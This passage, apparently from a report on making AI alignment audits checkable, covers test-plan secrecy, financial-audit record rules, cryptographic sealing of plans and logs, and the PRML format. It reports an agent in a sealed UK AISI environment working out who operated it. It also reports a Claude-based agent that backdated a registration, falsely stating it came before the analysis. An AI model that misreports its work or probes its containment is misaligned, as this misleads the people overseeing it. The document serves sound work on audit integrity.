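Publishing a test plan could make the tests easier for models to recognise, even if models can recognise many tests unaided. Scenarios posted online may end up in the training data of later models. A model with internet access may find them during the test. The developer may also train the model on the scenarios, or on close imitations, until it behaves well in them without behaving any better elsewhere.

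OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. This advice is mainly about capability tests, where a leak makes a model look more skilled than it is, while a leak in an alignment audit would make it look safer.

Developers ought to fix what auditors find, so they can legitimately train against a behaviour that an audit has found. But a general improvement and a narrow patch look the same on scenarios the developer has already seen, so auditors need new scenarios to tell them apart.

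The harm from publishing a test plan depends on when it is published. A model can't have memorised a plan that appeared after its training ended. If an auditor tests one fixed version with no internet access, publishing the plan on the first day of the audit mainly endangers later audits. But developers sometimes release a different version from the one tested, as with Opus 4.5, and a developer that keeps training the model during the audit could use the plan.

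Secrecy also has limits, because a test environment can reveal information that the plan does not. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI placed an open-source agent in a sealed-off part of its research platform in April 2026. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Who may see the plan

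Some parts of a plan are much more sensitive than others. The number of runs and the decision rule are of little use to a model or a developer that wants to pass, whereas the scenarios and the judge's criteria are very useful. The main ways of keeping scenarios secret differ in who can check the auditor:

| Option | Who sees the scenarios | Who can check the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private registration | Only the auditor, unless it chooses to open the plan | Nobody until then |
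| Delayed release | Everyone, after a set date | Anyone, but perhaps only after the model is on sale |
| Trusted third party | A reviewer, before the tests | The reviewer; everyone else has to trust it |
| Publishing the method only | Only the auditor | Anyone can check the sample size, exclusions and decision rule, but not the scenarios |

Private registration is the weakest option because a digital fingerprint can show that a sealed plan has not changed, but not that it was the only plan. An auditor could seal five plans with different decision rules and later open the one that suited the results, which would still carry a genuine date. A registry could prevent this by showing how many plans each auditor has filed for each model.

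Delayed release lets outsiders see everything, including whether the scenarios were any good. But released scenarios can't be reused, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. AISI's automated pipeline suggests that producing them need not be very expensive. The registration should include the release date, because an auditor with an embarrassing plan could otherwise keep finding reasons to wait.

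A third party can check the scenarios before a developer decides whether to release a model, but only if it is independent and free to report what it finds. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks from Anthropic's own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal report, and expected different terms in future. The disclosure is useful, but if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers might never have learned that it existed.

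Outside reviewers can be useful even before they start work. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR. AISI is also giving METR transcripts of the July incident for an independent review, which is especially valuable because AISI's own decisions about internet access helped cause the incident it was investigating.

Publishing the method without the scenarios has few drawbacks and would expose many of the changes auditors can make after seeing results, though not the replacement of a difficult scenario with an easy one. The options work better in combination. An auditor could publish the method, lodge the scenarios with a reviewer before the tests, and release them on a fixed date after they are retired.

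### Keeping the plan from the developer

Test plans are hardest to keep from the developer, but there is a good argument for doing so until the tests are over. A developer that knows the scenarios can train against them or object to the awkward ones before they are run. An auditor that must show its questions in advance may also drop those most likely to cause trouble, particularly if it needs the same company's cooperation for the next model. Keeping the plan secret from the public does not prevent these problems if the developer can see it.

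An outside auditor often runs a model on the developer's own servers. The developer could then read the scenarios as they arrive, so sealing the plan keeps it secret only until the first run. The developer could promise not to store or read the auditor's traffic, but outsiders would find that promise hard to check. It could also let the auditor run a copy of the model on separate machines, although someone might steal the copy.

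Developers also have fair reasons to want access. They may spot mistakes in a test, such as the faulty instructions in some of the July runs, and they can't fix behaviour they aren't allowed to examine. These reasons mostly justify access after the tests. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group could read redacted versions. An audit plan could set similar terms in advance, including the date when the developer's access begins.

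## Working papers in financial auditing

Outsiders can check an audit only if the auditor has kept a record of it. Financial auditing has some of the most developed rules about such records, because investors rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the work behind it. Auditors must keep working papers, which record the procedures they performed, the evidence they obtained and the conclusions they reached. The rules were written for company accounts, but many of them don't depend on what the auditor is examining and could also apply to audits of AI models.

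### What the file must contain

In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that also inspects their work. In May 2024 the PCAOB (2024) replaced five older standards, on matters such as independence, training and due care, with AS 1000, which sets out an auditor's general responsibilities. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* contains the detailed rules on working papers. Many other countries use an international standard, ISA 230. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes its own edition, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), which adds a few national rules.

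Both standards require that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit be able to understand from the file what the team did, found and concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Oral explanations can clarify the file but can't replace missing written evidence. The PCAOB took the idea from a rule for government auditors, and the wording has barely changed since the original standard appeared in the Federal Register (2004).

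Under AS 1215, auditors must also keep any information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter, along with a record of what they did about it. A team member who still disagrees with the conclusion should put that in writing. ISA 230 is less strict. It requires auditors to explain how they dealt with the contradiction, but allows them to discard incorrect or superseded documents and notes of "incomplete or preliminary thinking". This keeps files readable, but lets auditors choose which of their earlier thoughts a reviewer will see.

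| Rule | AS 1215 | ISA 230 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for completing the file | 14 days after the firm releases its report | Ordinarily 60 days after the date of the report; the UK makes this a fixed limit |
| Changes after that | Additions only, with the date, the person's name and the reason | No deletions during the retention period; additions and modifications need a reason, a date and names |
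| Retention | Seven years | Ordinarily at least five years |

AS 1215 also addresses deviations and abandonment, two problems that arise with registered plans. Auditors must record any results that called for a significant change to the planned procedures, and what they did in response, much as researchers should disclose deviations. If they abandon an audit, they must still complete the file within 14 days and keep it for seven years, so a record remains even if they stopped because the audit was going badly.

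The 14-day deadline is new; auditors previously had up to 45 days (Federal Register, 2024). It applies to the largest firms for financial years that began on or after 15 December 2024, and to other firms for years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Most smaller firms will therefore first have to meet it in early 2027, when they finish auditing the 2026 accounts.

A revised AS 1215 takes effect on 15 December 2026, the same day as QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work. The board voted in September to relax QC 1000 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, approved the amendments without moving the start date (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes into force*). The IAASB, which writes the international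 standards, is consulting on changes to three of them, but not to ISA 230 (IAASB, *Strengthening Risk-Based Audit Framework*).

### An invented finding, from invoice to inspection

Suppose a US firm is auditing the 2026 accounts of a tractor manufacturer. The team has decided that errors totaling more than $3 million would matter to investors. Auditors call this threshold materiality.

Companies sometimes record next year's sales early to make this year look better, so a junior auditor examines every sale above $1 million from the last week of December. The audit file records which sales ledger was used and the selection rule, so anyone could pull the same invoices. One invoice is for $4 million of tractors, which left the factory on 29 December. But the junior auditor finds an email that allows the dealer to return unsold tractors until June, and adds it to the file with the invoice and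 the delivery record.

The junior auditor thinks the company shouldn't count the sale yet. The manager disagrees, because dealers rarely return anything. The partner in charge asks the company for its list of past returns, which shows that dealers sent back about 1% of tractors over three years. After consulting the firm's accounting specialists, the partner accepts the sale with a small deduction for expected returns. The email stays in the file with the specialists' advice and the partner's reasons. The junior auditor still isn't persuaded and adds a signed note saying so.

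The junior auditor and the manager sign and date their work. The partner lists the disagreement in the engagement completion document, a summary of everything significant in the audit. Before the report goes out, a partner from outside the team reads the summary, follows its reference to the email and asks whether this dealer had the same terms in earlier years. The manager finds the old contracts, which show the same terms, and adds them to the working papers.

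The firm releases its report on 26 February 2027, so it must complete the file by 12 March and keep it until 26 February 2034. In April the manager finds a letter from the dealer that should have been in the file. The manager may add it, with a note of the date and the reason, but can't take anything out.

That autumn, a PCAOB inspector reads the file, notices that nobody checked whether the company's list of returns was complete, and reports a deficiency. The sale may have been proper, but the auditor didn't have enough evidence to say so.

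### Why the rules are strict

The US rules are a response to the collapse of the energy company Enron. In October 2001, as the SEC began asking questions about Enron's accounts, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large quantities of documents and deleted emails. They stopped only in November, after the SEC subpoenaed the firm. Andersen's written policy told staff to keep one central file containing only what was relevant to supporting the firm's work, and not to destroy anything related to threatened litigation. In October, an Andersen lawyer and several managers reminded the Enron team to follow the policy, and the shredding continued.

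A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge's instructions let jurors convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients and staff. Even when no one intends a crime, a policy of keeping only supporting material produces a file that makes every conclusion look sound. AS 1215's rule on contradictory evidence prohibits such a policy.

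The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, created the PCAOB to replace a system in which auditors had largely overseen their own profession. The act required the new board to make auditors keep their working papers for at least seven years. It also made destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

The next big scandal involved improving files rather than destroying them. PCAOB inspectors had repeatedly criticised audits by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about planned inspections, and in March 2016 someone still at the board leaked the new list of planned inspections. Senior KPMG staff then had colleagues go back over the listed audits and revise the working papers, although the firm had already issued its opinions. *Select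 Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (Center for Audit Quality, 2016) describes an alert that PCAOB staff happened to issue within weeks of that leak, warning the whole profession against improperly altering files in connection with an inspection. KPMG learned of the leaks from someone inside the firm in 2017 and reported them. It paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019.

Large companies usually publish their annual accounts in February, so when the list leaked in March, auditors would still have had time to complete many files under the 45-day limit then in force. A 14-day limit leaves much less time to pass off improper changes as ordinary tidying.

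### What inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors read parts of selected files rather than repeating the audit, and list the most serious problems in Part I.A of a public report. A Part I.A deficiency means that the firm had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion when it issued it. The headline figure is the share of inspected audits with at least one such deficiency.

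In 2025, PCAOB staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The table combines these results with earlier ones from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Clients of the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market.

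| Inspection year | Big Four | Six largest networks | All inspected firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 12% | | |
| 2021 | 16% | | |
| 2022 | 26% | | |
| 2023 | 26% | 34% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 26% | 38% |
| 2025 | 8% | 13% | 23% |

These figures don't measure how common bad audits are. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* explains that the board chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, and only some at random. The rate could change if the board chose audits differently or its inspectors became more or less strict, even if auditors worked as before.

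This matters because the regulator changed a great deal over the same period. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, describes these events in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Disciplinary actions also fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board still conducts inspections, but its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, intends to revamp the programme, according to Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026).

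Kramer suspects the Big Four's 8% reflects a more lenient regulator. If nothing had changed between 2024 and 2025, a fall that large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. Kramer also notes that the four firms' inspection reports all carried the same date in 2025 but were spread over two months in 2026. Firms can challenge a draft before the board approves it, so the delays might mean some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. Kramer admits this is speculation.

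Other figures make it less likely that the board was simply protecting the most powerful firms. The rate for small US firms outside the big networks also fell, from 53% to 32%. The Big Four's rate had been as low as 12% in 2020, so 8% is less unusual than it looks next to the figures since 2022. General leniency is harder to rule out, although the rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%. Logothetis has said the board is still trying to identify what produced the results.

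Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections to them confidential. An experienced auditor with no connection to the PCAOB could not trace the 8% back to the decisions behind it.

### Whether records and inspections improve audits

A falling deficiency rate would be weak evidence that inspection works, even if the board had never changed, because the inspectors produce the figure. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the worldwide share of inspected audits with a finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% in 2025. The rise may mean that audits got worse or that regulators in some countries got stricter.

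Comparisons that use other measures of quality are more informative. Some countries have refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, even though companies based there sell shares in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares foreign companies' auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, but the pattern also appeared in changes over time. This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful.

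The study doesn't show whether the documentation rules helped. The board began inspecting firms at about the same time as it wrote its first documentation standard, so their effects are hard to separate. In practice, inspectors need the files, and auditors have less reason to keep thorough files if nobody will read them.

Critics object that the rules encourage defensive paperwork, which protects the auditor without helping to find errors. Auditors do have an incentive to produce it, because inspectors see the file and not the audit. According to ISA 230, recording every judgment is neither necessary nor practicable, but an auditor who fears an inspection may do it anyway. The KPMG case is an extreme example. Senior staff thought that revising the papers would improve the inspection results, even though it could not improve opinions the firm had already issued.

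The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), written on behalf of the profession, notes that of 312 audits inspected in 2025, apparently those of the six largest networks, only one led a company to correct its published accounts. The deficiency rate was 13%, so about 40 of the audits had too little evidence behind them. The low number of corrections suggests that many deficiencies concern accounts that were right anyway, but they are still worth correcting because an audit with too little evidence could have missed an error.

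A longer memo about the list of returns would not have helped the tractor auditors, because the list would still have been untested. A documentation rule is more useful when it requires the evidence itself than when a signed checklist is enough.

### What carries over to alignment audits

Financial auditing's record-keeping rules would need little change for alignment audits. An alignment auditor could write for an experienced outsider, keep evidence against the conclusion, let colleagues record their dissent, and close the file on a fixed date, after which nobody may delete anything. None of these rules requires agreement about what makes a model aligned, though what the file should contain is a separate question.

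Judging the contents of the file is harder. In finance, the auditor and the inspector use the same accepted accounting rules to decide when a company may count a sale, though they can disagree about how to apply them, as the tractor team did. Alignment auditors have no comparable rules for deciding whether a badly built dataset is sabotage or a mistake. An inspector could check that two people had read the transcript and given their reasons, but might have no accepted standard for telling them they were wrong.

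Materiality doesn't transfer easily either. Financial errors are all in the same currency, so auditors can add them up and compare the total with a threshold. Alignment auditors have no obvious way to add a fabricated test result to an attempt to deceive a user. They can set a threshold for one kind of behaviour, such as the 0.5% for sabotage in the example plan, but someone has to justify that number, and some acts would matter even if they happened only once.

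The largest difference between financial auditing and AI auditing is legal power. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, much as an AI developer may pay an outside tester. The PCAOB partly makes up for this because it can demand the files, publish what it finds and punish firms that don't cooperate. AISI had no such power when Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release.

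One detailed attempt to bring auditing practice into AI companies starts from inside the company. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a team that reports directly to the board of directors and checks whether the company's controls work. Such teams are already standard in listed companies and banks. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of review:

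- **Model:** whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour, and whether safeguards block harmful outputs
- **System:** whether logging, access controls and incident response work in practice
- **Governance:** who approves a release, and whether warnings reach the people who decide

Reviews of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest. Governance changes more slowly, so a review of it stays useful for longer. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists, with different levels of access to sensitive information. They compare possible designs but don't test any.

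The model-level examples are mostly about capabilities, so the proposal's main use for alignment audits may be at the governance level. Even without an accepted measure of alignment, an internal auditor could check whether the alignment team had kept the runs it excluded, or whether the executives who approved a release had seen a dissenting note.

The weak point of an internal audit is independence, because the auditor works for the company whose model is under review. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that real independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. KPMG staff altered files even though the firm was legally separate from its clients and a regulator could punish it. A developer could make an internal audit more credible by letting an outside body choose some of the files at random and read them, without telling the company in advance which ones.

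## Keeping a record that a reviewer can check

An outside body that picks an audit file at random needs to see the transcripts, the conclusion, and which tests the auditor abandoned and why. It also needs some assurance that nobody tidied the file before handing it over.

The most detailed official advice on what to record is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which government bodies from nine countries and the European Union issued in July 2026. It covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, which is what an alignment audit measures. Most of its advice on records would still apply to an audit unchanged.

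### What belongs in the file

When evaluators adjust a test as they go, the network wants them to document each iteration, including what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. They should also list the settings they tried and discarded, and explain their final choice.

Suppose an auditor is practising sabotage scenarios on an older model. "Fixed the prompt in scenario 14" would be a nearly useless entry. A useful one might be:

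> Scenario 14, version 3, 12 March, 15:40. This version adds the location of the test data, because the model had spent nine of ten practice runs looking for it. The number of runs that reached the task rose from one to nine, and the number flagged for sabotage rose from none to two.

An alignment reviewer most needs the last sentence, because the auditor only meant to supply a missing file location, but the change also affected how much misbehaviour the test found. With fifty such entries, a reviewer could check whether the auditor was more likely to keep changes that lowered the number of flags than changes that raised it.

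A full file for an alignment audit might contain these records:

| Record | What the auditor keeps | What a reviewer can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Version, the company serving it, settings, and whether safeguards were on | Whether the developer released the model that the auditor tested |
| Harness | Version of the code, tools, instructions and token budget | Whether a software change explains a change in behaviour |
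| Scenarios | Every version, with the date and reason for each change | Whether the auditor softened or dropped scenarios that caused trouble |
| Judge model | Its version, every draft of its criteria and its full output | Whether the criteria became stricter or looser after the first flags |
| Runs | One line for every run started, including crashes, refusals and discarded runs | How many runs lie behind the headline rate |
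| Transcripts | The complete text, including tool results | Whether the model did what the report describes |
| Human readings | Who read which transcript, when, their verdict and their reasons | Whether a second reader would agree |
| Exclusions | The rule applied, who applied it, and whether they already knew the outcome | Whether bad runs were easier to exclude than clean ones |
| Disagreements | Each person's view before the discussion, and how the team settled it | Whether a senior colleague overruled the people who read the transcripts |
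| Exchanges with the developer | Requests, comments on drafts, and the changes that followed | Whether the developer influenced the tests or the wording |

The network's advice covers most of the first six rows. The network advises evaluators to keep complete logs of both the tested model and the judge model, along with the version of the code. The name of the company serving the model matters because the same model can have materially different abilities when different companies serve it.

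Each log should also have a label stating the purpose of the run, such as debugging, development or final test. The auditor should apply the label before the run starts. Otherwise, the auditor could easily discard a bad result by deciding afterwards that the run was only for debugging.

The last four rows mostly go beyond the guidance, which doesn't cover the interpretation of results. They matter more in an alignment audit than in a test with an answer key, because the findings depend heavily on how people interpret transcripts. The row on developers would have been useful for METR's October review, which changed slightly after Anthropic's feedback. With the draft and the comments on file, a reviewer could confirm that the changes were slight.

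### What logging software captures

Auditors can use existing software for most of this. Inspect, the open-source testing software that AISI released in 2024, keeps detailed logs of every evaluation. According to AISI, Apollo Research builds all its new evaluations on Inspect, and METR built its testing platform on it.

Meridian Labs, founded by Inspect's creator, makes a companion program called *Inspect Scout*. It searches the transcripts with language models or simple pattern matching to find refusals, badly configured tests and signs of evaluation awareness. Scout's record of each transcript includes the messages, tool use and any limit that ended the run, so a reviewer can pick out the runs that stopped early.

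Software like this is necessary because nobody can read every transcript. AISI analysed almost 6,400 transcripts, each dozens of pages long, from one set of testing exercises. At 30 pages each, they would total about 190,000 pages.

These tools are weaker at recording why people made their choices. To check a scanner's accuracy, users compare its output with human labels. In Meridian Labs' example, each label consists of a transcript's ID and the word "true" or "false", with no column for the reader's reasons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has a tool in which several models review each transcript. CAISI says each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. A file that combined the two methods would therefore record more of the reasoning behind a model's verdict than behind a person's.

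This is easy to fix, since human readers could fill in the same fields. In AISI's November audit, the researchers judged every flagged run they read to be a false alarm. If they had recorded a reason and the message numbers for each verdict, a second reader could check them in an afternoon.

Decisions not to do something are harder to capture. If an auditor reads 20 transcripts from a scenario, finds it unconvincing and never uses it again, the log will contain the transcripts but not the reason the auditor stopped. Someone has to write that reason down, preferably the same day, before later results can influence it. Testing software could require users to enter a reason before they retire a scenario or exclude a run.

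### How to seal a plan and a log

Even a complete file is only as trustworthy as the people who keep it, but a cryptographic hash function can make later changes visible. It turns any file into a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same file always has the same fingerprint, changing one letter changes most of the fingerprint, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

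An auditor can use this to fix a plan without showing it to anyone:

1. The auditor finishes the plan, adds a long random value and computes the fingerprint of the two together.
2. An independent service signs the fingerprint with the current date and time, and the auditor publishes it.
3. After the tests, the auditor publishes the plan and the random value.
4. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the published one.

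The random value prevents guessing. Suppose the developer knows the auditor's standard template, and only the number of runs and the number of permitted hits are secret. There might be a few thousand plausible combinations, and the developer could compute the fingerprint of each on a laptop in moments and see which one matches. With a long random value added, the developer would have to guess that too.

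An outside service has to supply the date because an auditor can change the date on a file by changing the computer's clock, as Yamada (2018) points out in *How to Crack Pre-registration*.

A log grows during the audit, so it needs a different method. The auditor can chain the entries by including the previous fingerprint in the calculation of each new one. A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, starts with a fingerprint of 5. For each batch of runs, the auditor multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number of flagged runs, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

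| Batch | Flagged runs | Calculation | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5 × 31 + 2 = 157 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 60 × 31 + 1 = 1,861 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 × 31 + 0 = 558 | 73 |
| 4 | 3 | 73 × 31 + 3 = 2,266 | 35 |

The auditor publishes the last fingerprint, 35. If someone later changes batch 2 to show no flagged runs, its fingerprint becomes 17, which changes the next two to 42 and 44. The last fingerprint in the log then no longer matches the published one.

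The toy version is easy to cheat. Adding 31 imaginary flagged runs to batch 3 would cancel out the change to batch 2 and bring the final number back to 35. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a compensating change.

A chain protects only the entries covered by a fingerprint the auditor has already published. An auditor who publishes one fingerprint at the end of an eight-day audit could have rewritten the whole log on the last evening. Publishing one every night would leave only the current day's entries open to change.

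Checking one entry in a chain means recomputing the chain, so large public logs usually arrange their fingerprints in a tree. Suppose a log has four transcripts, A, B, C and D. The auditor combines the fingerprints of A and B into one, does the same with C and D, then combines the two results into a single fingerprint for the whole log and publishes it. To prove that C was in the log, the auditor gives a reviewer transcript C, the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The reviewer can then compute the fingerprint for the whole log and compare it with the published one, without seeing the other three transcripts. For the 598 transcripts in the example plan, a proof takes at most ten fingerprints. An auditor could show a reviewer one alarming transcript, prove it came from the sealed record, and keep the other scenarios secret for the next audit.

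These methods are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the chaining method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. The tree method now runs at internet scale in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites. *Right to History* (2026) cites a calculation that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

Good records don't guarantee reliable measurements, however. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a pre-registered study of language models as observers, made a log entry before and after every model call, so even a failed call left a trace. An interrupted run could resume only if the log so far matched the beginning of the frozen plan. When a run finished, the software fingerprinted every file and locked the folder. The records had no defect that a software engineer would notice, but both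 registered campaigns failed their own test of measurement reliability.

### PRML, a format for sealed claims

One developer, who runs a small Estonian company, has tried to package these steps for AI evaluations in a format called PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) and software called falsify. Before a test, the user writes down the measure, the pass mark, the fingerprint of the dataset and a few other details in a strict layout, so that the same content always produces the same fingerprint. An outside service can then timestamp that fingerprint. Users can publish the claim at once or only its fingerprint.

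In the developer's demonstration, the registered claim is that a model's accuracy is at least 0.85. Lowering that threshold to 0.80 changes the start of the claim's fingerprint from 9cb2a71b to 77559d46, and the software reports tampering, even though the measured accuracy of 0.934 meets both thresholds.

An add-on for Inspect also records the model version and the number of samples, then checks the finished log against the claim. The decision rule in the example plan would fit the add-on's format if written as "fewer than one confirmed case of sabotage in 598 tasks". The format has no obvious place for the exclusions, the judge's criteria or the requirement for two human readers, so an auditor would have to seal the full plan as well.

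According to the software's documentation, a receipt shows that the claim existed by a certain time, but not that the test came later, that the reported result is true or that the pass mark was sensible. In a funding request on Manifund, the author describes the missing link between a claim and the run that tested it as the main remaining technical gap.

PRML is also almost unused. Its author wrote all four versions of the software, so their agreement is weak evidence that the design is sound. Manifund's *independent cryptographic review of prml* asks for money to pay an outsider to try to break PRML, for example by making one sealed claim open as two different ones. The author also worries that a successful review would change little if nobody else used the format.

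Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme, asks participants in writing to publish the thresholds they use to interpret results. The author read all 29 case studies from 2025 and 2026 and reports that a reader could recover the decision rule, meaning what would have counted as a good result, in only three. One of the three gave an explicit number.

The person who made this count is trying to sell a remedy, but has published the classification of each document so that others can dispute it. The case studies also provide little evidence about audits of frontier models because, as the OECD notes, the sandbox tests applications and not the models underneath them. Still, the count suggests that asking people to publish thresholds isn't enough to make them do it.

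An assurance firm told the author that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. The author calls this the best objection so far. If the client and the firm each hold a dated copy, neither can change the plan without the other being able to tell, so a public fingerprint adds little for them. It would add more for outsiders, who may have reason to distrust both.

The author has set a public test of demand. Development will stop, apart from maintenance, unless by 1 February 2027 someone requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, pays for work that uses the format, or builds it into an existing testing framework. An earlier version of the funding page gave a deadline of 1 December 2026 and counted only adoption by a framework. The author disclosed the change on the page and acknowledged that a project about fixing criteria in advance should not silently edit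 its own.

### A registration dated a day too late

A timestamp shows that a plan existed by a certain time, but not whether the results already existed. Yamada describes researchers who finish an experiment and then register a plan that predicts what they found. Readers would see a genuine registration with a genuine date. *Big little lies*, a review of ways to manipulate an analysis, notes that researchers do sometimes write their registrations after the experiment.

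Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, reports a case from November in which dates revealed a problem with registration. An AI agent built on Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up a series of capability studies under Dong's direction. The studies tested how well models find faults in code, results and data produced by other models. The agent was supposed to register every study that used model calls before making the first call.

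One analysis examined why the checking models had missed some faulty programs and caught others. It compared how often the specification had left unclear what the program should do for the two groups. The agent computed and saved the difference, then registered the analysis a day later in a document that wrongly stated the registration came first. Dong has withdrawn the document and now describes the analysis as unregistered. An earlier amendment had set the basic method, but some of the comparisons had no earlier record.

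The problem is visible because the result had a date as well as the registration. The registration's timestamp alone would have shown only that the document existed on the day it was filed. An alignment auditor should therefore date the runs and analyses as well as the plan. A nightly fingerprint of the log would date them automatically.

Dated records also exposed smaller lapses. The agent filed one amendment at the same time as the test items it was supposed to govern, and another after two pilot readings that it covered. But the project's records are not yet public, so readers must rely on Dong's own account. People can also rewrite the dates in a repository they control, so records of this kind are much better for detecting carelessness than fraud.

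The same project had two problems that dates can't solve. In one study, a model's original answers and run log were stored only in a temporary folder. A reviewer pointed this out, but the files were gone before anyone fixed it, so nobody can now check how the model arrived at its labels. Financial auditors have retention rules partly to prevent such losses.

In another study, models checked the wrong program in 384 readings. Every automated check passed because the checks only confirmed that the program was the same in each condition. The agent noticed the mistake while reading a rating sheet, when a program returned exactly the answer it had supposedly failed to give. A sealed log would have preserved all 384 readings without exposing the mistake.

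Alignment auditors have one advantage over psychologists in proving the order of events, because someone else usually controls access to an unreleased model. If the plan's timestamp is earlier than the first query the developer received from the auditor, the auditor can't have adjusted the plan to that model's answers. If the model is already released, the plan could say that the program that writes the scenarios will use the numbers from a future public lottery draw as its random seed. Transcripts containing those scenarios must have been produced after the plan, but the auditor could still have tried scenarios generated from other numbers before writing it.

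### Plans that stay sealed and runs that nobody logs

Yamada uses "overissuing" to mean registering many nearly identical experiments and reporting only the successful ones. A public count of each auditor's plans for each model would expose this even while the plans are sealed. If the register also numbers the plans, a reader who sees a result from plan 4 can ask what happened to plans 1 to 3.

An honest auditor might register separate plans for sabotage, deception and cheating on tests, so a large number of plans wouldn't prove misconduct. The register would need to require that every plan, including abandoned ones, eventually be opened with a note of what happened. It would also have to stop auditors from filing spare plans under another name or somewhere else.

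The developer could help by asking for a registration number before granting access and issuing one access key per plan. A spare plan without a key would be useless, because the auditor couldn't produce any runs for it. This would work reasonably well when an outside auditor wants to exaggerate a danger, since the developer would have a strong reason to enforce the rule. It would be much weaker when both want a reassuring result, and it would do nothing when the developer audits itself.

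Another gap is that some runs may never be logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of AI agents, states that completeness is not one of the system's goals. The system can reveal changes to the events it receives, but it can't tell whether it received them all. An auditor could switch off the recorder, run a scenario ten times and log only the run that looked best.

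A reviewer can check the auditor's log against the developer's own count of queries. Suppose the log contains 641 runs, including refusals and crashes, with an average of 80 calls to the model in each, for a total of 51,280 calls. If the developer counted 59,280, the log doesn't account for 8,000 calls, or about 100 runs. The auditor would have to explain the difference, which may have an innocent cause, such as a colleague using the same account.

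Comparing totals would not catch a single missing run, because its 80 calls would be less than 0.2% of the total and dropped connections could easily cause a difference that size. Matching individual calls by identification number and time would be much more sensitive. The developer could do this without reading or revealing any prompts, so the scenarios could stay private.

An audit organisation can also keep its own count of runs, which its researchers don't control. AISI routes calls to model providers through software that lets it audit those calls. If a researcher left out a run, AISI could find it without asking the developer. The organisation itself could still hide runs from outsiders, because it controls the count.

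In a developer's internal audit, both counts come from the same company, and its staff may be able to run the model on other machines, so matching counts would be weak evidence that the record is complete. A stronger check would require an outside party to control the machines, or the machines to produce evidence that the company couldn't forge.

### Audits inside secure hardware

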